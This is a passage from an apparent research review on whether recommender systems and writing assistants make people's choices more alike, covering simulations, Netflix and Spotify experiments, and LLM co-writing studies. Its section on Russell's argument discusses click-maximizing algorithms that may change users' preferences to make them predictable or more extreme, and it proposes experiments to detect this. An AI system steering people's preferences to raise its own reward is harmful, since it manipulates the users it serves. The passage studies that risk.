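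The researchers used an adoption rate to control how much users relied on the recommender. At a rate of 0.8, users picked from the recommender's list of 20 items 80% of the time and chose independently otherwise. The simulations used rates of 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. At the end of each simulated month, the recommender retrained on the choices made so far. After the first year, it used only the initial data and the choices from the latest twelve months.

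For an independent choice, the user considers a set of items. Of these, 40% are popular with everyone, 40% are ones the user has often chosen before, and 20% are random items that are new to the user. Each item then gets a score:

V = c + G·log(1 + s) + b/(1 + s) + noise

Here s is the item's popularity, and b gives a small boost to rare items. G is the user's own Gini coefficient, so users who concentrate on a few items are drawn more strongly to popular ones. The probability of choosing an item is proportional to e^(V/τ), where τ is higher for users who explored more in the real data. The first term, c, is the user's average number of interactions, which doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for every item.

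The formula has no term for how much a user likes a particular item, and personal taste enters only through the user's past choices. Simulated users lean toward popular items even if they never follow a recommendation. For a user with G = 0.5 and τ = 1, an item with 1,000 past purchases is about 9.5 times as likely to be chosen as one with ten, ignoring the rarity boost and the noise.

### The diversity paradox

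Some studies have found that recommenders make each person's consumption more varied but the population's consumption less varied. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. For example, if four listeners who each played a different song all switch to the same two songs, each listener goes from one song to two, while the group's total falls from four to two.

Barlacchi and colleagues argue that part of the paradox comes from when researchers measure diversity. Heavier reliance on the recommender generally went with more varied consumption at the end of the two years, but individual diversity fell over time at any fixed adoption rate. The adoption rate mostly affected how diverse people's consumption was at the start.

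The following Gini coefficients are invented to show how this works. A higher value means less diversity.

| Adoption rate | Individual Gini at the start | Individual Gini after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Diversity falls over time in both groups, but a comparison at the end shows more diversity in the group that relies more heavily on the recommender (0.50 against 0.60).

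The paper's description of the apparent gain in diversity as "illusory" seems too strong. The simulated groups differ only in their adoption rate, so the difference between them at the end is the effect of relying more on the recommender. In the invented example, heavier users of the recommender end up with more varied consumption than if they had relied on it less.

The fall over time is harder to attribute to the recommender. It was similar whether people followed recommendations rarely or often, which suggests that much of it has another cause. One possible cause is the choice formula, which draws people to popular items and to their own past choices. Another is the measure, because a Gini calculated over a growing purchase history may increase even if the person's habits stay the same. For example, someone who has bought three different things once each has a Gini of 0, which can rise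 only once they buy some things more often than others.

Collective diversity also fell over time, but the decline slowed. The decline also depended on the recommender. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the collective Gini on Amazon was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everyone always did. With the same recommender, coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while electrical outlets sold 86% less.

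### Which recommenders make users alike

User similarity depended even more on the algorithm. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025), which reports an earlier Amazon-only simulation, found that going from no adoption to full adoption raised user similarity by 110% under LightGCN, which learns from the network of links between users and items. Under NeuMF, a neural network that combines two ways of matching users with items, similarity fell by up to 33%. Both algorithms made each person's purchases more varied, lowering the individual Gini by about 11% under LightGCN and about 35% under NeuMF. Almost all of this gain went to medium and heavy buyers, and the purchases of the lightest 10% of buyers hardly changed.

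LightGCN made shoppers' purchases more alike because it recommended only the 20 most popular items. At full adoption, items ranked 21st or lower had no further sales for two years. People bought a wider range of items than before, but the range was the same for everyone.

The later simulations fit this explanation. Before running them, Barlacchi and colleagues measured the share of the catalog that each recommender suggested to anyone. On Amazon, the three algorithms that more than doubled user similarity had the lowest shares, at 1.7%, 4.1% and 7.5%. The other five ranged from 39% to 71%. SpectralCF, the lowest, suggested only about 25 of the 1,448 items, so different people's lists had to overlap a good deal. On Last.fm, DCN-V2 had the lowest share, at 7%, and increased similarity the most, though only by about 15%.

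Recommenders that barely distinguish between people pull them toward similarity, as a single forecast for everyone does, although here no objective rewards it. Personalization doesn't have to reduce accuracy. In the 2025 simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, NeuMF reduced similarity most and was also the most accurate recommender tested.

An uncertainty penalty could make a recommender's suggestions narrower, since it lowers the reward of items with little data for every user. Whether users would then become more alike depends on how much the remaining suggestions differ from user to user. Majority category domination doesn't measure this, because two people could each get half of their videos from the dominant categories without having any videos in common.

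### What the simulations assume about people

Simulations let researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed. Gao and colleagues could add a penalty without changing the model of users, and Chaney and colleagues could show the same simulated users ideal recommendations. On a live platform, nobody knows people's true tastes, and a company can rarely repeat the same two years under different conditions.

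The results depend on how the simulated people choose, though. If users give heavy weight to an item's position in the list, as in Chaney and colleagues' formula, showing them similar lists will make their choices more alike. If they leave when categories repeat, varied recommendations will do better. Barlacchi and colleagues acknowledge that their choice model omits price, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty. Shoppers who tire of an item after buying it several times would show less of the narrowing they report. They also say retraining frequency probably matters, but they hadn't yet tested it.

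The simulations can't show whether a recommender changes what people like. Gao and colleagues simulate users with fixed responses to each video, and Chaney and colleagues simulate users with fixed tastes. A recommender in these settings can change what users see and choose, but it can't gain by making their tastes easier to predict, which is the kind of steering Russell describes.

The experiments also test the penalty and the feedback loop separately. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty but didn't retrain on the results, while the Chaney and Barlacchi teams retrained repeatedly without a penalty. A combined experiment could run an agent like MOPO for two simulated years with monthly retraining, at several values of λ, and measure user similarity at each. Including λ = 0 would separate the effect of the penalty from the homogenization that the loop produces without it.

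## Field experiments and usage records from recommender platforms

None of the studies in this section tested a variance penalty. The platforms optimize clicks, viewing, purchases or retention, so the results can't isolate the effect of such a penalty. But the studies do measure how real people respond when a recommender changes, which the simulations had to assume.

The results cover three separate outcomes: whether each person's range of items narrows, whether people become more alike, and whether total demand concentrates on fewer items. The findings depend partly on what the comparison group sees, which may be no recommendations, a list of popular items, a page chosen by editors, or an older version of the same recommender.

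### Two months of updates at Netflix

Netflix periodically withholds new versions of its recommender from a small share of subscribers to measure long-term progress. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one such test, which covered 8,559,252 subscribers for 60 days in early 2025. The control group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the treatment group got every update Netflix released during the test, such as new model architectures and new training weights on plays, viewing time and thumbs-up ratings.

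Netflix optimizes signals like these as proxies for whether members will stay. Recommendations account for about 80% of viewing hours, so the system has a lot of influence over what people watch.

Aridor and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of every title's squared share of plays. If three titles have 50%, 30% and 20% of plays, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. This is also the chance that two plays picked at random are of the same title. With millions of subscribers, the two plays almost always come from different people, so the index is also a rough measure of how alike people's viewing is.

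The updates lowered the HHI of recommendations by 5.7% and the HHI of plays by 1.2%. Plays probably changed less because people also search for titles and continue series they have already started. The most popular 5% of titles lost share, and most of what they lost went to the next 45%. The share of the bottom half hardly changed.

Each subscriber also watched 1.2% more distinct titles, while total plays rose by 0.62%. By this count, people's range widened slightly, but the count doesn't measure how different the titles were, so a fifth crime drama adds as much as a first documentary.

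Aridor and colleagues, who all worked for Netflix, explain the shift with a simple model. When a recommender has too little data to predict whether someone would like a lesser-known title, it recommends a popular one instead. Better algorithms need less data to identify a match, so they do this less often. An uncertainty penalty has the opposite effect, because it lowers the scores of titles with little data. If the model is right, such a penalty should disadvantage lesser-known titles less as predictions improve.

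Both groups had personalized recommendations throughout, so the experiment measures the effect of improving a recommender rather than of having one. To estimate the effect of more drastic changes, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues built a model of what people choose to watch (*The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, 2025). In the model, a title's appeal depends on the person's viewing history and rises if Netflix recommends it. They fitted the model to the viewing of about two million US subscribers choosing from about 7,000 titles, then used it to simulate replacing the recommendations with three alternatives.

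| Replacement for the current recommender | Chance of watching anything on a given day | HHI | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% | −0.7% |
| The most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% | −0.1% |
| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% | +1.1% |

Around 2015, Netflix relied on matrix factorization, which infers a person's tastes from patterns in everyone's viewing. Although this method is personalized, in the model it concentrates viewing nearly as much as showing everyone the same list would. In this respect it resembles the simulated recommenders that drew on a small part of the catalog and made shoppers more alike. Netflix's current recommender leaves viewing almost as spread out as random suggestions would.

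Popularity lists have almost no effect on concentration as measured by the Gini coefficient, which compares all 7,000 titles. The effect is much larger when measured by the HHI, which gives most weight to the biggest titles.

Zielnicki and colleagues checked their model against a randomized experiment with eight groups of about a million people each. In each group, Netflix showed one category of titles more often and others less often. The model's predictions of which titles people would switch to had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual results. But these changes were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests, and much smaller than replacing the whole recommender. The researchers also used a basic, untuned version of matrix factorization, so the 37.5% may overstate how much Netflix's real 2015 system concentrated viewing.

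### Spotify listeners who narrowed and drifted apart

A Spotify experiment had a different result for individuals. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) studied 852,937 paying subscribers in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, the app's home screen showed each of them a shelf of ten podcasts. In the treatment group, a neural network picked the podcasts from each person's music history and demographic details. The control group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of the same gender, age bracket and country. Spotify's only aim was to increase podcast listening.

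The personalized shelf increased streams by 28.9%. Among people who streamed anything, it also changed what they heard:

| Outcome | Measure | Change with personalized recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's range | Entropy of the podcast categories they streamed | 11.5% lower |
| Differences between people | Average distance between a person's mix of categories and the group's mix | 6.0% higher |
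| Concentration of total demand | Gini coefficient for the 1,000 most-streamed podcasts | Fell from 0.692 to 0.642 |

Each listener chose from a narrower range of categories, but listeners became less alike and total demand became less concentrated. This is evidence against any simple account in which recommenders make people more alike.

As with the four listeners and four songs, narrowing people's choices makes them less alike if their choices narrow to different items. Popularity lists push everyone in a demographic group toward the same items, whereas personalized lists push people toward different ones.

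The measured narrowing is based on few podcasts per person. People who streamed a podcast only because of the personalized shelf streamed about 1.5 podcasts on average, and the shelf disappeared as soon as someone had streamed or followed one. The entropy therefore depends heavily on how many categories a podcast's creator has listed. Someone who streams a single podcast has an entropy of zero if it is tagged only "Comedy", but a positive entropy if it is tagged "Comedy" and "Stories". Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the decrease came from podcasts with fewer tags.

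The personalized shelf also drew 36% more listeners, so the two groups of streamers contained different kinds of people. To adjust for this, the researchers estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with either shelf, and their range narrowed too.

### Comparisons with no recommendations, and with editors

Results change when the comparison group sees no recommendations. Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, ran a randomized experiment at a large North American online retailer, with 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. Some users saw recommendations from collaborative filtering, which suggests items that similar customers chose. One version used customers' views and another used their purchases. The control group saw no recommendations.

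Both versions concentrated sales on fewer products, and the version based on purchases did so more strongly. Individual shoppers did not necessarily narrow their range, and some explored new product categories. But similar shoppers explored the same products, because two people who look at the same item see much the same suggestions. The gain in individual variety therefore didn't make total sales more varied. Simulations have also produced this combination, which is called the diversity paradox.

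Niche products sold more than they would have without recommendations but still lost market share. For example, if recommendations raise a hit's sales from 100 to 150 and a niche product's from 10 to 12, the niche product's share falls from 9.1% to 7.4%. Whether recommendations hurt niche products therefore depends on whether one measures sales or market share.

Evidence from a music store is less consistent. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes two randomized experiments by Matt and colleagues, each with a control group that received no recommendations. In the first, most of the recommenders made total sales more diverse. In the second, random recommendations made total sales more diverse, one form of collaborative filtering made them less diverse, and the other recommenders had no clear effect.

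Holtz and colleagues summarize an experiment by Claussen and colleagues on a news website, in which personalization by an algorithm narrowed what each reader read, compared with human editors choosing one page for everybody. The narrowing spread to parts of the site that weren't personalized, so readers seem to have carried the habit with them. Personalizing the front page also removes some of what readers have in common when they all see the same one. The two kinds of page resemble a separate forecast for each person and one forecast for everyone, although no one at the news site was penalizing forecast error.

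### What usage records add

Usage records can cover a longer period than a typical experiment, but they include people who chose whether to use a recommender, which makes it harder to tell what effect the recommender had.

In *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014) compared people's music purchases before and after they started using a service that suggests songs. They used a second group, who never saw the recommendations, to account for changes that would have happened anyway. The data came from iTunes purchases, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

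After people began to receive recommendations, they had more purchases in common. Hosanagar and colleagues attribute this to two effects. First, people bought more music, which increases overlap even if tastes stay the same. If two people each buy five songs at random from a catalog of 100, they can expect to share 0.25 songs, or 5% of what each bought. If each buys ten, they can expect to share one song, or 10%. Second, people bought a more similar mix of music than the extra volume would explain.

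The control group doesn't rule out the possibility that people who sign up for a music recommendation service already want to broaden their listening and would have moved toward well-known artists without it. The study also measures overlap in purchases, not tastes. Two people can both buy a song because a recommender made them aware of it, while their tastes stay as different as before.

Other records suggest that people's reading can narrow without personalized recommendations. Sonoda, Toriumi and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis and Modeling of Behavioral Changes in a News Service*, studied the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei before they developed a recommender for it. They grouped articles that shared many readers into clusters, then calculated the entropy of each person's reading across the clusters. For 1,037 readers who had joined in May 2017, average entropy fell about 14%, from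 0.718 in early June to 0.619 in mid-July. About a third of them broadened their reading over the same weeks.

New subscribers may sample many topics before they settle on a few, which would explain the fall. Sonoda and colleagues suspected that ranked lists on the site contributed. Either way, a researcher making a before-and-after comparison on a platform with a recommender would have attributed to the recommender at least some narrowing that happens without one.

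The same paper summarizes a study by Nguyen and colleagues (2014) of the film-rating site MovieLens. The films people rated became less diverse over time, but the decrease was small among those who followed the site's collaborative filtering recommendations. People who follow recommendations may differ in other ways from people who ignore them, and Sonoda and colleagues criticize the study for not examining this enough.

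Holtz and colleagues report that Anderson and colleagues (2020) found the opposite association on Spotify. Music that people chose themselves was more diverse than music that algorithms chose, and people whose listening broadened did so by relying less on algorithms. People with more diverse listening were also less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. This may be because variety makes people stay, or because curious listeners like Spotify more. If variety makes people stay, a platform that optimizes retention has a reason to broaden what people hear, whereas one that optimizes the next click may not.

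### Why the studies disagree

The table sorts the main results by the three questions. Each entry is the effect of the first system named, relative to the comparison. A blank cell means there is no direct answer to the question in the figures above.

| Study | Comparison | Each person's range | Similarity between people | Concentration of demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aridor and colleagues, Netflix | Updated recommender against an older version | 1.2% more titles | | HHI 1.2% lower |
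| Zielnicki and colleagues, Netflix model | Current recommender against popularity lists | | | HHI about 30% lower |
| Holtz and colleagues, Spotify | Personalized podcasts against popular ones | Narrower | Less alike | Lower |
| Lee and Hosanagar, retailer | Collaborative filtering against no recommendations | Can widen | Similar shoppers explore the same products | Higher |
| Hosanagar and colleagues, music purchases | Recommendations against none | Wider | More alike | |

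Personalization spreads demand out more than a popularity list does, but collaborative filtering tends to concentrate demand compared with having no recommendations. A company could therefore truthfully claim that its recommender makes demand more diverse if it compared the recommender only with a bestseller list.

The age of the algorithm may matter as much as the comparison group. The retailer and the music service used older methods, and the Netflix model suggests that older methods concentrate demand far more than current ones. No study here varies both the algorithm and the comparison group on one platform, so their effects are hard to separate. Podcasts, household goods and films also differ in how often people want the same item again.

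These results don't establish a general tendency toward conformity. Where demand did concentrate, the retailer's recommender produced that effect by matching products to similar customers, without any reward for reducing variation.

### Russell's claim about click-maximizing systems

A recommender could also make each person more predictable without making people alike. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell argues that social media algorithms do this because they maximize clicks. In a passage quoted in zdgroff's EA Forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), Russell writes that the best way to get clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to find items that people already like. A predictable user, he reasons, is easier to supply with items they will click on. He adds that people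 with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make users more extreme. He names the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

Suppose someone wants to read about politics on half of their visits and sport on the other half, in no order that the system can detect. If the system can show only one article per visit, it gets a click at most half the time. If the reader comes to want politics on every visit, the system can get a click every time.

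A system that maximizes clicks differs from one that minimizes forecast error, though. Click rates of 10% and 90% are equally easy to forecast, but a system that maximizes clicks would push toward 90%. For Russell's algorithm, predictability is a means to more clicks, whereas a variance penalty would reward predictability directly. Even firm evidence for Russell's claim therefore wouldn't establish the effect of such a penalty.

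zdgroff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but doubts that current ones do. Changing people is hard, so any gain from making them more predictable would probably be small compared with random noise, and compared with the gain from showing them what they already like.

A commenter on the post, reallyeli, offers a simpler explanation. People click on extreme political content, so a system that maximizes clicks shows them more of it. They may then become more extreme and click on such content even more, which leads the system to show them more. Both explanations would produce the same observations, including more extreme users and recommendations. They differ on whether the system shows people this content partly because of its effect on them. If extreme content had no effect on anyone's later behavior, Russell's explanation implies that training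 would favor it less. reallyeli guesses that training would favor it just as much, because it gets clicks immediately.

Another commenter, SamClarke, objects to asking whether an algorithm radicalizes people "intentionally". SamClarke argues that training selects the model with the best score, so if changing users improves the score, it doesn't matter whether the model has goals. reallyeli agrees that the word is unclear but says one can still ask why training selected a particular model.

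Whether an objective pushes people toward conformity depends on its time horizon. Training on past data doesn't reward changing users, but reinforcement learning on clicks over several months can. Flodorner, a commenter, points out that Facebook has experimented with deep reinforcement learning to decide which notifications to send. Such an agent could in principle gain from changing people, although the experiment didn't establish that this happened.

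Studies of politics on these platforms don't settle the question. Barlacchi and colleagues cite a large experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023) that found no short-term filter-bubble effects on political attitudes, and a study by Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) that found more exposure to extreme content along chains of recommendations. The two findings are compatible, because people can see more extreme content without changing their views. The simpler explanation also predicts greater exposure.

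### When the system learns instead of the user

A recommender can change people's behavior for weeks without changing what they like. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that wanted people to go to bed earlier. For one week, the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. It did this between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly selected group of users and compared them with a control group.

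The campaign backfired. Late-night use in the selected group rose by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and some of the increase lasted for weeks after the platform removed the boost.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them any, so it got little data to correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that data, and the recommender then showed those users more celebrity content. In the terms used for performative prediction, the recommender was learning the users' preferences rather than steering them. An uncertainty penalty would make this kind of mistake harder to correct.

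The randomization shows that the campaign raised usage, but the explanation for the increase relies on other evidence, such as which categories gained space in the feed and how effects varied with people's earlier exposure to celebrity videos. It is harder to rule out that a week of celebrity videos gave some viewers a new taste for them.

Researchers testing Russell's claim can't judge changes in users while the recommender keeps updating, because its predictions could improve whether it is learning about users or steering them.

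### Measuring how predictable people are

Researchers can measure predictability without relying on any particular recommender by calculating the entropy of a person's behavior. If someone visits site i with probability p(i), the entropy in bits is

S = −Σ p(i)·log₂ p(i)

This is the same measure of evenness as in DORL's reward, applied to one person's visits. Visits split equally among four sites have an entropy of 2 bits, the information needed to identify one of four options.

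This formula ignores the order of visits. Kulshrestha, Oliveira and colleagues (2020), in *Web Routineness and Limits of Predictability*, give the example of a person who alternates between checking email and Facebook. Each site gets half of the visits, so the entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. But anyone who has noticed the pattern can predict every visit, so the researchers also calculate an entropy that accounts for repeated sequences, which is 0 for this person.

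From the browsing records of 2,148 German internet users, Kulshrestha and colleagues estimate that the best possible algorithm could predict a person's next location on the web 85% of the time on average. The figure varied considerably between people, partly with age, other demographic characteristics and browsing habits.

Such percentages depend on how researchers convert entropy into accuracy. The usual method solves an equation based on Fano's inequality, a result from information theory:

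S = H(Π) + (1 − Π)·log₂(N − 1)

Here Π is the highest possible accuracy, N is the number of options, and H(Π) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability Π. If S is 2 bits, Π is about 81% with 100 options and about 89% with 10,000. The estimate rises by 8 percentage points even though the person is no more regular.

Xu, Ding and Li (2026), in *On the Accuracy Limits of Sequential Recommender Systems*, argue that this makes the method unreliable for recommenders. Their catalogs are huge, and it is unclear whether N should count every item or only those the system considers showing. The method also overestimates accuracy when people are hard to predict. Xu and colleagues instead treat a person with entropy S as if they were choosing evenly among 2^S options, which gives an accuracy of 1/2^S, or 25% for S = 2 bits.

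The best algorithm could achieve anything between the lower bound of 25% and the upper bound of 81%. For Russell's claim, the level of predictability matters less than whether it changes. Xu and colleagues found that their estimates ranked datasets in much the same order as the best accuracy that real recommenders had achieved, with a rank correlation of up to 0.914. They suggest tracking predictability over successive periods, which would show whether users were becoming more regular.

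Neither study compares people who use a recommender with people who don't. An average of 85% could reflect habits that people would have anyway, such as checking email every morning. Falling entropy wouldn't be enough to establish a recommender's effect either, since entropy also fell among Nikkei's new readers before they had a personalized recommender.

### An experiment that would separate the explanations

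zdgroff proposes a simple test. Researchers would randomly give one group a recommender and withhold it from another, then put both groups in the same environment and check whether the first had become more predictable. Using the same environment matters because a narrow menu makes anyone look predictable while they are choosing from it.

The Spotify experiment came close to this by accident. During the two weeks, people with the personalized shelf also narrowed their listening slightly in parts of the app that the experiment hadn't changed, where entropy was 3.3% lower. This suggests that the recommendations affected what people looked for on their own. Afterward, both groups saw about the same amount of podcast content, and the differences in entropy quickly shrank or disappeared. Holtz and colleagues conclude that brief exposure had no lasting effect on listening. That is some evidence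 that recommendations don't easily change tastes, but the experiment lasted only two weeks and the shelf disappeared after the first stream, so it is a weak test of what years of daily recommendations might do.

Even a clear result from zdgroff's test wouldn't separate the two explanations, because both allow recommendations to make people more predictable. reallyeli therefore suggests giving the algorithm a choice between an item that people are likely to click on and one that gets fewer clicks but makes the people who click on it more polarized.

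Suppose item A gets a click 10% of the time and has no later effect. Item B gets a click only 6% of the time, but showing it makes people easier to serve, which raises the chance of a click on each of the next ten recommendations from 10% to 11%.

| Item shown | Expected clicks now | Expected clicks on the next ten recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| B | 0.06 | 1.10 | 1.16 |

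A system that maximizes immediate clicks would choose A, and one that maximizes total clicks would choose B. The simpler explanation can't account for a choice of B, because fewer people click on B now.

A full experiment could combine the two proposals. Researchers would randomly assign people to a recommender trained on immediate clicks, one trained on clicks over several months, or none. They would record how often each recommender gave up immediate clicks to show items like B. Then they would freeze both recommenders, show everyone the same unpersonalized list for a few weeks, and compare the entropy of people's choices. Freezing the recommenders would stop them from learning more about users during those weeks, which the short-video platform's recommender continued to do.

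If Russell's explanation is right, the long-term system should choose B more often and its users should be more regular on the shared list. If both systems chose the same items, the simpler explanation would be enough, even if users had become more regular. If the long-term system chose B but its users were no more regular on the shared list, B might have worked by giving people information. zdgroff gives the example of introducing someone to a new YouTube channel, which makes them more likely to click on its later videos without changing what they want.

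Researchers could use nonpolitical items, such as a long-running cooking series for B, to avoid deliberately polarizing anyone. They could also test a variance penalty by adding a fourth group that gets the long-term system with a penalty for variation in each user's clicks, and comparing it with the group that gets the long-term system alone.

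## Experiments with people who use or train language models

People who use a recommender mostly choose from what it shows them, while those who write with a language model, a program that generates text from a written request, can describe what they want, ask for changes and rewrite the result. This takes effort, so they may settle for a text that differs somewhat from what they would have written alone.

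People who use language models could come to write more alike for several reasons, only one of which is a variance penalty. A model may fill in whatever a user leaves unsaid with what is typical, which amounts to averaging over people, and users may accept the result to save effort. Developers may also add an explicit variance penalty, which lowers the score of answers that people rate differently.

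### Trading fidelity for effort

*Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models the combined effect of averaging and saving effort. In the model, people differ in their tastes, such as how formal they like their emails, and these tastes follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ_p². A user sends the AI a message s, which equals the user's taste plus random noise with variance σ_U². A longer or more careful request has less noise. Edits to the AI's output also count as part of the message.

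The AI knows the distribution of tastes and how noisy the message is. It returns its best guess:

output = κ·s + (1 − κ)·μ, where κ = σ_p² / (σ_p² + σ_U²)

The weight κ (kappa) is 0 if the user explains nothing, so the output is the population average. It approaches 1 as the message becomes exact. The user decides how much to explain by minimizing

expected squared gap between output and taste + λ × effort

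where effort is −½·ln(1 − κ). Explaining nothing takes no effort, and explaining a taste exactly would take an infinite amount. Here λ is the price of effort, not of variation. A user can also work without the AI at a fixed cost and get exactly what they want.

The table applies these formulas with μ = 0, σ_p = 1, λ = 1 and a cost of 1.2 for working alone.

| User's distance from the average taste | Weight on the message (κ) | Output's average distance from the average taste | Squared gap | Cost of effort | Total cost |
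|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 1.57 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 1.12 |
| 3 | Works alone | 3 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

Users close to the average accept the default because it almost suits them. The gap between the output and their own taste grows with their distance from the average until about 0.87, where explaining what they want starts to be worth the effort. Beyond that point, more unusual users explain more and get a closer match, and the most unusual do the work themselves. The gap is therefore largest for users just below 0.87, who find the default just good enough to keep. The most unusual users are still the worst off overall, because of the effort they put in.

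To see why outputs vary less than tastes, suppose everyone puts in the same effort. Messages then have a variance of σ_p² + σ_U², because they contain both real differences in taste and noise. The AI multiplies each message's distance from the average by κ, which multiplies the variance by κ²:

variance of outputs = κ²·(σ_p² + σ_U²) = κ·σ_p²

At κ = 0.5, outputs have half the variance of tastes. In the full model, people choose different amounts of effort, but Castro and colleagues prove that outputs still vary less than tastes if everyone uses the AI. With the settings in the table but no option to work alone, about 61% of users would receive the same default, and outputs would have roughly half the variance of tastes.

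Nothing in this model rewards similarity. The AI tries to give each user what that user wants, and it uses the average only because it lacks information. If explaining took no effort, outputs would vary as much as tastes, even though the AI would still start from the average. Homogenization in this model requires both that the AI start from the average and that users save effort by explaining less.

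### When retraining leads to collapse

If the developer trains the next AI on these outputs, that AI will learn to predict less variety and give the same message less weight, so users will have to explain more to get the same result. Some won't bother, which will narrow the next round of training data. This feedback loop resembles the one in recommenders, but it can occur even if the AI makes no errors.

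If everyone uses the AI, the outcome depends on the people with the most unusual tastes. Suppose nobody's taste is further than a distance B from the average. A user who accepts the default output then loses at most B², the square of the largest possible gap, so explaining their taste can't reduce their loss by more than that. As the AI's expectations narrow, a message precise enough to change its output eventually takes more effort than this reduction is worth. Even the most unusual users then accept the default, and Castro and colleagues prove that all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds.

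If tastes have no such limit, there is always someone for whom the default is bad enough to make explaining worthwhile. Outputs therefore never become identical in a finite number of rounds, although their variance may still shrink toward zero. If extreme tastes are so common that the variance of tastes is infinite, the variance of outputs stays infinite too. If tastes are normally distributed, the researchers believe that the variance of outputs shrinks to zero, but they haven't proved it. Simulations can't settle this because a computer has to cut off the extremes, which creates the limit that guarantees collapse.

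The collapse result assumes that people's tastes have limits, which is presumably true for something like email style. But it also assumes that nobody works alone and that each new AI learns only from the previous AI's outputs. The simulations also produced partial convergence, in which some outputs gathered around a few popular alternatives to the default.

One of several remedies that follow from the model is to preserve people's ability to work without AI, which keeps the variance of outputs above a fixed minimum. In the simulations, diversity fell until the users with the most unusual tastes stopped using the AI. Their own work then entered the training data, so the next AI served unusual tastes better. These users came back, and diversity began to fall again. If they lost the skill to work alone, this protection would weaken.

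Developers can also make tastes easier to communicate, for instance by letting users save instructions. If tastes have limits and communicating them gets easier too slowly, outputs can become identical before it is easy enough. Once the AI's predictions contain no variety, users' messages no longer affect its output.

A third remedy is to add human work to the training data, and whose work is added matters more than how much. With a starting variance of 1, adding the work of the most unusual 1% of people left the variance of outputs at 0.57. Adding the work of the 50% closest to the average left it at 0.05, because the AI already produced similar material.

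### Do writers converge?

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could request one three-sentence idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five.

The researchers converted each story into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. They then calculated the cosine similarity between each story's embedding and the average embedding of the other stories in its group. A higher score means the two embeddings point in more similar directions. On a scale of 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72. Scores in the group without AI spanned 8.1 points, so the increases equal 10.7% and 8.9% of that range, which is different from a 10.7% or 8.9% increase in similarity itself.

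Readers rated stories as more novel when the writers had access to AI, by 8.1% when writers could get up to five ideas from it. A story can be more original than what its author would have written alone and still resemble other people's stories. The participants couldn't ask the AI to write the story for them, so the convergence probably came more from a shared source of ideas than from pasted text.

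In other early studies, people had more opportunity to save effort. Sarkar's *Intention Is All You Need* (2024) summarizes an experiment with 758 consultants. Most of those with access to ChatGPT kept around 90% of its text, and the ideas of the group with access varied less than those of the group without it. In another experiment, people who captioned images with predictive text used fewer words that the system would not have predicted. Their captions were therefore more predictable, though not necessarily more alike.

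People in an experiment may accept a language model's first suggestion just to finish. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) tested whether a reason to be original changes the result. In one trial, 200 people each wrote a short story of 250 to 350 words. In another, 400 people each wrote a pitch of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of the participants in each trial could use GPT5-Mini however they liked. Jo and Raghavan also offered half of the participants a bonus for originality and the other half a bonus for technical quality.

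The AI's full drafts were very similar, and many stories began with the narrator waking up. Participants' edits restored much of the lost diversity, but on most embedding-based measures the final texts were still more alike than those of people who wrote alone. Among people with AI, the originality bonus made the pitches more diverse. Stories were also more diverse with the bonus, but that difference was not statistically significant. Even with the bonus, people who used AI produced less diverse texts than people without AI.

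These results support the effort explanation, because the model and the task were the same and only the reward differed. However, only the highest-ranked entries earned the originality bonus, whereas anyone who met the standard could earn the quality bonus, so competition may explain part of the effect.

The results also complicate the model by Castro and colleagues, which treats all effort alike. Story writers with the originality bonus spent up to 50% more time on their requests to the AI without a matching gain in diversity. Much of the recovered diversity seems to have come from people's own edits. People with more experience of AI also relied more on its suggestions and produced more similar texts. If experience makes it easier to explain what one wants, the model predicts that they would rely less on the suggestions and produce more varied texts.

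Asking the AI for more variety may not help much. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites evidence that collections of AI-generated texts add new content more slowly than collections of human-written texts, even when researchers change the prompts or settings to encourage variety.

### A null result, and whether convergence lasts

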